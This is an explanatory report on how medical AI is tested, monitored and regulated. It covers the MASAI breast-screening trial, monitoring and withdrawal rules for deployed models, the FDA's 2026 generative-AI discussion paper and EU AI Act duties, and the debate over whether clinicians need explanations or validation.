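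The researchers checked for harm before the trial ended. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the interim results for the first 80,033 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In the later analysis of the whole trial, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 29%, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

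The main outcome, *interval cancers*, took longer to measure. These are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial's final results came out in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman joined.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
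| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than the usual method, which they defined as at most 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval, 18% more, is just within that limit, so AI-supported screening met the trial's standard.

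The MASAI trial counted 82 missed cancers with AI and 93 without, which Lund University's press release, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, describes as "fewer missed cancer cases". But the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't show that AI caused the drop. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference this size.

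The rise in sensitivity is statistically stronger but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra cancers found at screening would still have raised sensitivity to 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. Most of the gain therefore comes from finding more cancers, some of which might never have caused harm.

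The *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* position paper argues that the extra cancers reflect a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but harmless cancers can also be small and confined to the breast. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 in the AI group, which had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Two years of follow-up can't show how many of the other extra cancers would have become dangerous later.

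Even so, MASAI is far better evidence than an AUC measured on stored mammograms, because it tested the software together with the radiologists who used it, in an ordinary screening programme.

### One update later

The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1, which has a different architecture and more training data, became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's final results.

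Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of the model on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations from 2009 to 2018. The AUC for all cancers rose from 0.908 to 0.928 with the newer version. Of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, version 1.7 gave 642 the top score and version 2.1 gave it to 689. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist would have checked the rest, so the update would have cut their number from 95 to 48.

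The update made some results worse. Eleven cancers found at screening lost their top score. Among the 200 interval cancers, 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it, so the total fell by one. The new version also gave the top score to 642 more examinations overall, each of which would need a second reader.

This kind of comparison is quick and cheap, and its results suggest that version 2.1 would likely do at least as well as 1.7 in Malmö. But the radiologists who read those mammograms never saw either version's marks. Larsen and colleagues say the effect on recalls and false positives remains unknown.

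### Why trials are expensive to repeat

A trial in a new country can test the software in a different role as well as on different patients. In Sweden, the software replaced one of two radiologists for most women. The American PRISM trial has no second reader to replace, and compares a radiologist working alone with one who has AI support. UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence* describes the plan, which covers hundreds of thousands of mammograms and uses the same software, Transpara.

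Britain is running a larger trial, EDITH. ISRCTN's registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a planned enrolment of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. On each clinic day, a centre uses either the standard two readers, AI as a check after a human reader, or AI to decide how many people read each image. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* puts the cost at £10 million. Enrolment is due to run until November 2028, and the interval cancer results need three more years of follow-up, so they can't be complete before late 2031.

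LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* quotes a lead researcher who says her team has already tested four AI systems for accuracy. If the NHS ran a separate trial of MASAI's size for each system, in each of the two ways of using it and on three makes of mammography machine, it would need 24 trials and about 2.5 million women. Around 1.9 million women attended NHS breast screening in 2024/25, so the trials would occupy the whole programme for more than a year. An update to any system would also put some of the results out of date.

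EDITH partly avoids this problem by pooling centres and by comparing the AI systems on stored mammograms near the end of the trial. This comparison can show which system works best with which mammography machine, but it doesn't measure how radiologists respond to the AI's output.

Effects on small groups of patients are also hard to measure. MASAI recorded 175 interval cancers across its two arms, so a group that made up 5% of the women would have had about nine, too few to tell whether AI helped or harmed that group.

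A general-purpose model makes the problem worse because each use must be tested against its own outcome. A trial of how well a chatbot summarises records is little evidence of how well it advises on drug doses. A report from a summit held by the medical journal *JAMA* warns that such tools can do so many tasks that they "seriously challenge the traditional intended use framework" (quoted in Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026, *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare*).

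### Watching the inputs

Monitoring would be a cheaper way than clinical testing to check new versions of a model and its use in new places. But *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found monitoring plans for only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools. The paper describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

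The fastest check is for the hospital to compare each week's model inputs with a record from when the model was working well, which doesn't require any diagnoses. Suppose 10% of patients used to have no lactate result, and this week 60 out of 400 have none. The expected number is 40, and chance alone would produce 60 or more only about once in 1,000 weeks. The hospital should find out whether the laboratory has changed its routine or a data feed has broken.

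False alarms are a problem if the hospital tracks many inputs. If it tracks 200 and each has a 1 in 20 chance of setting off a false alarm in a given week, staff would get about ten false alarms a week. A stricter cut-off that lowers the chance to 1 in 1,000 reduces that to about one every five weeks, but small changes then take longer to detect.

To check whether images have changed, engineers can train a second network to tell this month's from last year's. If it does no better than guessing, it has found no change. But such a network can be too sensitive, like the one that recognised which hospital an X-ray came from. It would flag almost any new imaging machine, whether or not it affected the diagnoses.

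Checks on inputs can also miss a harmful change. If a new treatment halves the risk for patients with certain test results, their inputs look the same, but the model's predictions for them are twice as high as they should be.

### Waiting for the diagnoses

Measuring accuracy requires the right answers, which may take days for sepsis and years for cancer. In the meantime, a hospital can estimate accuracy from the model's own probabilities:

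estimated sensitivity = (sum of predicted risks for flagged patients) / (sum of predicted risks for all patients)

Suppose the model flags 200 patients with an average predicted risk of 30% and leaves 1,800 unflagged with an average predicted risk of 2%. The expected number of cases is 60 in the first group and 36 in the second, so the model's estimated sensitivity is 60/96, or 62.5%.

This works only if the model's probabilities are still accurate. If a change in patients has made the model overconfident, the estimate will be overconfident too. A safer method is for doctors to review a random sample of recent cases, including some that the model didn't flag. Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to use tests that control their own error rates and need few such reviews.

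Repeating an ordinary statistical test makes false alarms more likely. If a hospital tests a stable model every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. A test meant for continuous use therefore needs a stricter threshold at each check.

### Silent trials and rules for withdrawal

In a *silent trial*, the model runs on current patients' data, but the staff who treat them don't see its output. Engineers connect the model to the live records, keep its version and alert threshold unchanged, and store each prediction with the time it was made. Later they compare the predictions with what happened to the patients. This can reveal faults that tests on stored data miss, such as a laboratory result that reaches the model two hours after the doctor has acted on it.

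A hospital can also run an updated version silently next to the one in use. A silent trial can't show whether doctors would respond to the alerts or whether patients would benefit.

Once a model is in use, the hospital needs to know when to switch it off. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) recommends defining alert thresholds when setting a system's objectives, and naming the people responsible for handling anomalies. Setting the thresholds early makes it harder to explain away bad results later.

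The threshold has to allow for chance. If a network normally catches 90% of pneumonias and a hospital confirms 20 cases a month, the network should miss about two a month. If its sensitivity drops to 80%, it will miss about four. But a network that still catches 90% will miss four or more in about one month out of eight, so a rule based on a single month would raise frequent false alarms.

Six months of monitoring gives 120 pneumonia cases. If the hospital suspends the network after 19 or more misses, it has about a 3% chance of suspending a network that still works and a 90% chance of catching one that now detects only 80% of pneumonias. By then, the faulty network will have missed about 12 more pneumonias than it should have. The hospital could check more often, but it would have to accept more false alarms or a greater risk of missing the fault.

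Monitoring detects some failures only after patients have been exposed to them. Tobey and colleagues describe research on recalled AI devices, which found that most of those from public companies had not been clinically tested. One of the researchers commented that if AI hasn't been tested on people beforehand, its use on patients becomes the test.

### When a correct warning counts as a false alarm

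Monitoring becomes misleading when doctors act on the model's predictions. Suppose the model issues an alert that a patient is about to deteriorate, a doctor treats her early, and she recovers. The record now shows an alert but no deterioration, so a simple audit would count the alert as a false alarm.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate without extra treatment. The model flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100. When staff can see the alerts, they prevent 60 of the 80 deteriorations.

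| | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 40 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 80 | 20 |
| Flagged patients who don't deteriorate | 70 | 130 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Alerts that look correct | 53% | 13% |

The model hasn't changed, and 60 patients have avoided harm. But a hospital with a rule to withdraw any model whose sensitivity falls below 70% would switch it off.

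Retraining on these records would be worse, because the new version would learn that patients with the most alarming results usually do well. For the same reason, the pneumonia models in the 1990s learned that asthma was protective.

The error can also make a model look more accurate than it is, for example when the definition of sepsis depends on a doctor ordering cultures and antibiotics, as it did in the latest study of Epic's model. An alert that prompts those orders helps the patient meet the definition, so the model may be credited with predicting a case that counts as sepsis partly because of the alert.

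This matters most for models that predict events doctors can prevent. It matters less for models that detect cancer on a mammogram, because a biopsy confirms the cancer before treatment can remove it.

The most reliable solution is to keep a comparison group. If the hospital in the example withheld a random 10% of its alerts, about 15 flagged patients would get ordinary care, and eight of them would deteriorate, which recovers the true figure of 53%. But the alerts would have prevented deterioration in about six of those eight patients, so withholding them becomes hard to defend once staff believe the alerts work. Withholding alerts is easier to justify before release, or when a hospital can't start every ward at once and chooses at random which go first.

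### Monitoring in practice

Few hospitals have published results from this kind of monitoring. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes one working system for an AI agent inside electronic health records. The system combines controlled experiments, scoring against a checked rubric, clinician feedback, technical monitoring and cost tracking. The paper concludes that continuous monitoring through several channels is feasible, though this is easier to show than that monitoring prevents harm.

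An earlier project monitored AI scribes, which write notes from conversations between doctors and patients. It covered 20 providers and 8,527 encounters, and measured documentation time and burnout but not whether the notes were accurate or complete. A scribe that saved time by leaving out symptoms could therefore have scored well.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) says that complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be sufficient on their own for generative AI. A patient can't complain about a missed diagnosis before someone discovers it. The paper also warns that organisations keep their data in separate systems. If a model misses a woman's cancer at one hospital and another hospital diagnoses it a year later, the first hospital may keep counting her result as correct.

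## What do regulators accept when complete testing is out of reach?

Regulators accept tests on a sample of cases, sometimes followed by a study with patients and by checks after a device goes on sale. Neither the US nor the EU requires manufacturers to test a model on every input or to explain it completely. For generative devices, the FDA doubts that even its usual sampling is practical, and it is considering an approach closer to how doctors are licensed.

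The FDA's device centre set out this idea in a discussion paper dated August 18, 2026. The centre attributes the difficulty of complete testing to the range of possible inputs and outputs, but collecting realistic conversations and judging the replies is harder. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to do what the paper describes.

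### The two axes of risk

The FDA would first place each function of a device on two axes, one for how independently it acts and one for how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output. At the low end of the first axis, software gives information, such as a heart disease risk score, without recommending anything. At successively higher levels, it directs the user towards an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, and acts alone.

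Innolitics, a firm that helps manufacturers get devices cleared, reports the FDA's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low and advice on adjusting insulin ranks high, although both are only text on a screen. Among software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

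The required evidence could increase with the risk. But the law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), points out that the FDA doesn't specify how much evidence it would require for each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to the three existing device risk classes.

A hypothetical chatbot asks patients about their symptoms and advises them to stay at home, see a doctor or go to an emergency department. It directs people to act but takes no action itself, so it falls in the middle of the first axis. It ranks near the top of the second axis because wrong advice about chest pain could kill someone. Adding "talk to your doctor" to every reply wouldn't make its advice less directive.

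Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two more concerns that apply to this chatbot. Patients may be less able than doctors to judge whether an answer is reliable, and a conversation that begins with general facts about heartburn can end with the chatbot telling the patient to stay at home.

The FDA also counts both missed emergencies and unnecessary hospital visits as errors. Suppose 10,000 people use the chatbot and 200 of them have an emergency. If it sends 95% of the emergencies to hospital, it misses 10. If it also sends 10% of everyone else, it causes 980 unnecessary visits, and fewer than one in six of the people it sends have an emergency. A chatbot that sent more people to hospital would miss fewer emergencies but cause more unnecessary visits. The FDA hasn't specified what trade-off it would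 accept.

### Putting a triage chatbot through the two stages

The first stage is *benchmarking*, which means running the device through large sets of prepared cases without using it to care for patients. Testers would use the finished product, including its prompts and safeguards, because a score for the underlying language model is weak evidence of how the chatbot built on it performs. The FDA lists ten elements to choose from. The right-hand column gives invented tests for the chatbot.

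| FDA element | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | A patient with "heartburn" mentions arm pain in the fourth message |
| Staying within scope | A user pleads for an antibiotic prescription |
| Expressing uncertainty | The symptoms fit both a harmless and a dangerous condition |
| Clinical knowledge | The patient takes two drugs that interact |
| Gathering information | The patient doesn't mention breathlessness unless asked |
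| Calculation | A parent asks for a dose based on a child's weight |
| Communication | The patient reads poorly |
| Robustness | Testers reword the same symptoms and change their order |
| Performance in subgroups | Patients describe the same symptoms in different dialects |
| Agentic skills | The chatbot can book an ambulance (if it has that function) |

The manufacturer would set its methods and pass marks in advance. The judges would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the language model. According to Innolitics, the FDA wrote that this "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM", so a language model could apparently do the grading. That model might make the same mistakes as the chatbot, much as separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Doctors would need to grade some of the same replies to check for this.

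The second stage, *clinical confirmation*, tests the device in conditions closer to ordinary use. The FDA describes five methods and doesn't expect every device to need a prospective study.

The least demanding method is to run the chatbot on stored records, such as transcripts from a nurse's telephone line. A *shadow deployment*, the FDA's term for a silent trial, would use current conversations instead. In both cases a nurse asked the questions, so neither method shows whether the chatbot would have asked about arm pain.

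Trained actors could play patients and let the chatbot lead the conversation. If it caught all of about 300 acted emergencies, that would suggest a miss rate below 1%, but only for emergencies like those in the scripts. Clinicians could also judge the chatbot's advice in real cases. The most demanding option is a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial.

The result also depends on what the device is compared with. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, reports that the FDA is considering comparisons with a panel of clinicians, with typical clinical practice, and with the care patients would get without the device. Suppose the chatbot recognises 92% of emergencies, nurses on the telephone 96%, and patients deciding for themselves 85%. Comparing the chatbot with patients deciding for themselves is reasonable in a town without a nurse telephone line, but not if a hospital closes its line after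 buying the chatbot.

A manufacturer could make testing easier by restricting what the chatbot can do. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational system on the outside with a fixed protocol inside. If a protocol uses only a few facts, engineers can check every combination of them. They would still have to sample conversations to estimate how often the language model extracts the wrong facts.

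### Does an exam work for a model?

Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) quotes the FDA's reason for borrowing from medical licensing: "clinicians are not evaluated through exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter". That is true, but an exam is useful only if a candidate's answers are a good guide to what they will do in other situations.

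Examiners know a lot about how people generalise. A doctor who can explain why a heart attack causes breathlessness will probably recognise a heart attack when a patient describes it in unusual words. Doctors also spend years treating patients under supervision before practising alone.

Those assumptions may not hold for a language model. In the exam-question experiments by Bedi and colleagues and by Linzmayer and Elhadad, replacing one answer option or adding one misleading sentence often made models answer wrongly. Misleading claims can sway doctors too, so the fairest comparison would give doctors the same altered questions.

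An exam also lacks the statistical guarantee of a random sample of patients, because testers write the cases themselves. The regulator has to assume that the model generalises from the test cases to real patients, and researchers don't understand these models well enough to be sure it does. Clinical confirmation can provide this guarantee, but only if testers include every eligible patient or a random sample of them.

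Models can be tested more extensively than doctors in some ways. A model can answer 100,000 questions and give a fresh response to 50 versions of the same case, which a doctor can't do. The FDA's robustness element uses this by testing repeated runs and rewordings. Innolitics reports that the FDA also recognises that public test questions may have been in a model's training data. Independent organisations could address this by keeping secret sets of questions.

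A model's mistakes can also affect more patients than a doctor's. A doctor who doesn't recognise an unusual kind of heart attack puts her own patients at risk, whereas a widely used chatbot would make the same mistake wherever people rely on it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to the word "competency", arguing that it implies human-like or general ability, and asks for tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. Such tests would give clearer results, but generalisation would still be a problem because testers can try only some of the ways an emergency might present.

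### Less evidence before sale, more checks afterwards

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterward. The manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after major changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics strongly supports this trade, arguing that a study before release tests only one version of a device and can bankrupt a small company. It sells services to these manufacturers, so it has an interest in cheaper routes to market. Its point about versions is sound, but monitoring would be bad at catching the triage chatbot's worst errors. If the chatbot wrongly tells a patient to stay at home, the patient may die there or go to a hospital that never learns what the chatbot advised. Reviewers could catch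 the error only if they sampled that conversation and it contained enough information to show that the advice was wrong.

Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that FDA guidance already lets manufacturers fill some gaps with data collected after release, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She regards benchmarking and clinical confirmation as new names for verification and validation. She also thinks the FDA did not first address how a manufacturer should specify what a device with variable outputs is supposed to do. Without that specification, there is no clear basis for setting a pass mark.

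The consultation closed on October 19, 2026, and drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The Chamber of Commerce wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on the axes. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage manufacturers to design around them. It also opposes treating every tool for patients as riskier.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that doctors' and hospitals' groups want technology companies held responsible for the safety and performance of their tools because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Hospital Association had already asked for post-release evaluation standards for vendors and developers in a December 2025 letter (AHA, 2025).

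In an earlier consultation, the manufacturers' group MDMA argued that "locked" models, which don't change on their own, may not need monitoring, according to Healthcare Dive. This is a poor argument, because a locked model can still perform differently on different patients, as the first version of Epic's sepsis model did.

Developers can rerun benchmarks without a hospital's help, but they usually can't find out what happened to a patient, so making them legally responsible would not be enough unless hospitals also shared outcomes.

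Formal rules could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later. The head of the FDA's digital health centre told the news outlet STAT that the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Congress may separately let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) reports that Senator Bill Cassidy's draft PATIENT AI Act would do this. The draft is open for comment until December 1.

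### Planned updates

The FDA can approve some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. According to Covington, such plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress authorised them. The FDA's December 2024 guidance divides a plan into three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If an update stays within the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application.

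For example, the chatbot's plan might allow retraining every three months if the new version recognises at least 95% of 600 test emergencies and wrongly sends no more than 10% of other cases to hospital. A version that recognised 576 emergencies (96%) could pass and still miss several that the old version caught, just as Transpara's update gave some cancers lower scores while improving overall. A better plan would also limit these new misses.

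Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by luck. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing and a developer tries 20 of them, with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test cases.

A company that builds its chatbot on another company's language model may not control when that model changes. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is asking how manufacturers should detect these changes, and is considering options that range from internal documentation to FDA authorisation before release. The FDA might also let model developers voluntarily file confidential information with it, including details of training data and commitments to announce updates. The manufacturer would still have to prove that its own device works.

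### What the FDA asks about explanations

These files would make a model more transparent to the FDA, but not to doctors. In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles under which manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. A manufacturer that can't explain a device's logic can still provide the other information.

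According to Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, another FDA document suggests that qualitative methods could help describe how transparent and explainable a generative model is. But none of the ten benchmarking elements, as Innolitics lists them, directly tests whether the reasons a device gives for its output are what led to it.

Explanations matter more legally under a rule that exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients doesn't qualify, so neither CheXNet nor the triage chatbot could use this exemption.

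A doctor might review the basis for a recommendation by checking the guideline and the patient's test results behind it, without tracing the computation. With a language model, the doctor could agree with a sound medical argument and still not know that a misleading hint in the question had produced the answer.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that an independent body must assess under the EU's device rules. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for professional users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. They must also describe features that help explain its output, but only "where applicable".

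Article 13 sets no test of whether an explanation is faithful, so a manufacturer could supply a heatmap as one of those features even if it poorly reflected what the network relied on. The instructions must also report performance for specific groups "when appropriate", which could be more useful. A doctor would learn more from the collapsed-lung network's lower AUC in patients without a chest drain than from most heatmaps.

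Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its relevant abilities and limitations, watch for signs of malfunction, avoid relying on it automatically, and override or stop it. A radiologist can do this without knowing what CheXNet's seven million weights mean, but is unlikely to override a wrong answer without noticing the error.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Manufacturers must state the accuracy measures in the instructions. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs distort what it learns later. Article 9 also requires them to test against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The use of probabilistic thresholds implies that the law does not require them to check every input.

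The US standard, "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, also leaves room for uncertainty. In both systems, someone therefore has to decide how much accuracy, testing and explanation is enough for a particular use.

The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices. An emergency triage chatbot might face the earlier date because the Act separately lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed that Articles 13 to 15 no longer apply directly to medical devices. If that becomes law, similar duties would have to come through the EU's device rules.

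## Does a doctor need an explanation to use a well-tested model?

A doctor doesn't need an explanation of every output if researchers have tested the model thoroughly on patients like hers. But few clinical models have been tested that thoroughly, and in experiments, explanations have not reliably helped clinicians notice when a model is wrong.

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) describes the two main positions. On the *Validation View*, a doctor is justified in using a black-box model's output if the model has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and medical devices. On the *Explanation View*, she is justified only if she also gets a post-hoc explanation that lets her understand why the model produced the output.

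Both views could be wrong. Testing might not be enough, but the doctor might need something other than an explanation, such as a check at their own hospital. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of 34 publications, found no consensus and no trend towards either side over time.

### The case for relying on tests

The review describes London, a philosopher, as the figurehead of those who put accuracy first. The argument rests on a comparison with drugs:

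1. Doctors are justified in prescribing a drug if good trials show that it works, even if nobody knows how.
2. A well-validated model is like such a drug.
3. So doctors are justified in using a well-validated model, even if nobody knows how it reaches its outputs.

The history of medicine supports the first premise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing theories have also done harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Trials later showed that this theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which were supposed to prevent the disease. They developed lung cancer and died more often than the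 comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue more generally that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a model that calculates chemotherapy doses. The evidence that it is reliable could include checks against known answers, tests of its robustness, its record in use and expert judgement, none of which requires anyone to follow the computation.

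Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining a model with a second program only moves the problem to that program. A radiologist who sees a heatmap needs some reason to believe that it shows how the network works, and the program that drew it may be just as hard to follow as the network. This is a good reason to demand evidence for an explanation, but researchers can get such evidence without following either computation. For example, they can test the heatmap by covering the highlighted region and rerunning the network. By Durán and Jongsma's own standard, an explanation method that kept passing tests like this would be reliable too.

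Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) warn in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that the explanation typically comes from a second algorithm fitted to the black box's outputs, so the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. This leaves doctors with what the paper calls "ersatz understanding", in which they feel they know how the model works but don't. Changing a few pixels in an image can also produce a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to say why.

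Holm describes a related problem. If a heatmap highlights the lower left lung and a radiologist can see fluid there, she will probably assume that the network responded to the fluid, even though the heatmap shows only a location.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) concludes that rigorous internal and external validation is a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. It cautions against requiring explanations.

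*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) adds that people find it hard not to read an explanation as a statement about causes. Suppose a pneumonia model lists asthma as a reason for a patient's low predicted risk of death. A doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous might dismiss the model, although its prediction could be correct for a patient who will get the usual intensive care. If the listed reasons match what she believes, she might trust the model too much. The paper argues that trust should come from validation and from studies of how a model affects decisions.

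Requiring explanations could also reduce accuracy. The 2025 review argues that because explainable models are a subset of all possible models, the best explainable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall. That is true, but developers can choose only among the few models they have trained, using test data that may not show which one will do best at another hospital.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that patients benefit from an accurate output only if doctors and patients interpret it well. They therefore suggest that a preference for accurate black boxes may be the "lethal prejudice", a term some critics have applied to the preference for interpretable models.

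### Is a model like a drug?

The second premise of the drug argument is much weaker than the first. A drug is a fixed substance. Chemists can check that every tablet contains the same dose of the same molecule, and pharmacologists can measure how quickly the body absorbs and removes it.

A manufacturer can replace a model with a new version, and a newer Transpara was available before the MASAI trial's final results came out. Even when the software stays the same, its inputs change with the scanner, the laboratory and staff habits. The first version of Epic's sepsis model did much better at some health systems than at others, although the formula was the same. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies between hospitals. They cite Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, which they say was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

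Drugs also work better for some people than for others, and doctors often prescribe them to patients unlike those in the trials. But a drug's effect depends mostly on human biology, which is much the same in New York and Copenhagen. A model's accuracy may depend on where technicians put the letters on an X-ray or when doctors order antibiotics, and a hospital can change either practice in a week.

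Doctors also tend to know something about a drug even when its main mechanism is unknown. If they know the liver breaks it down, they can be careful with patients who have liver disease without waiting for a trial in that group. Partial knowledge of a model can help in the same way. A hospital that knows a sepsis model uses antibiotic orders can guess, before counting any alerts, that many will come too late. The comparison with drugs therefore supports having some explanation of a model, but only the people who buy and monitor the model need it, and they need it once rather than for every patient.

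The comparison with drugs also works only for models that have been tested to the same standard, and most haven't been. A doctor who prescribes a drug with an unknown mechanism can rely on trials that measured what happened to patients. Hardly any AI devices have a public trial like that, so a strict reading of the drug argument would justify using very few of those now on sale.

Babic and colleagues see this problem, and they want regulators to focus less on explanations and more on well-designed trials, at least for some higher-risk devices.

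### The case for an explanation

Hatherley and colleagues (2026) argue that post-hoc explanations can be useful even though they don't reproduce a model's reasoning. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and other people rely on those reasons anyway. Holm makes a similar point about science. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, but it still helps people understand how gases behave.

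Neither comparison fully works for heatmaps. Physicists know that the ideal gas law breaks down at high pressures and low temperatures, but nobody can tell a radiologist which films a heatmap will be wrong about. Holm accepts that explanation methods do not yet meet the standard of validated scientific models. A human colleague who says "the base of the left lung is white" gives a reason that anyone can check on the film, even if she reached her diagnosis another way. A heatmap shows the radiologist where to look, but it doesn't include a statement to check.

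A language model's written reasons are closer to a colleague's. Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who rejects an upgrade because there is no money for it, when his real concern is how it would affect his own role. The lack of money is still a good reason to reject it. But he would also reject the upgrade if there were money, so anyone who believed his stated reason would predict his behaviour wrongly. Similarly, a chatbot's medical argument may be a sound reason to treat this patient, even if a misleading hint produced the answer, but the doctor can't use it to predict what the chatbot will recommend for the next patient.

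### Consent, appeals and blame

Holm's main argument concerns *shared decision-making*, in which doctor and patient discuss the evidence and choose a treatment together. He borrows an example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch. A black-box model ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removing both breasts first. The doctor can tell her that the model is accurate and list the side effects, but can't tell her why this treatment is more likely to work than the others. Holm concludes that validation isn't enough for decisions of this kind, though it may be enough for others.

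The woman needs to know not just the ranking but how she is likely to do with each treatment. A list of the features that contributed most to the ranking wouldn't help her much. Suppose the chance of the cancer returning is 4% if surgeons remove both breasts and 6% if they remove one. She can decide whether two percentage points are worth the larger operation. Those figures have to come from trials or careful comparisons of treatments, because a model trained on ordinary records can fail to separate the effect of a treatment from differences between the patients who get it and those who don't.

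The 2025 review also questions whether consent requires an explanation of the model. Doctors already treat *idiopathic* illnesses, which have no known cause, and nobody argues that these patients can't give informed consent. When a model gives treatment advice, the review argues that a doctor with other knowledge to go on can explain her own reasons to the patient, while a doctor with none couldn't judge the model's explanation anyway.

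The second half of the dilemma doesn't always hold. A doctor who doesn't know the right chemotherapy dose would still notice if the explanation showed that the model had used a weight of 80 kg for a patient who weighs 50 kg. But a plain list of the inputs would reveal that mistake just as well.

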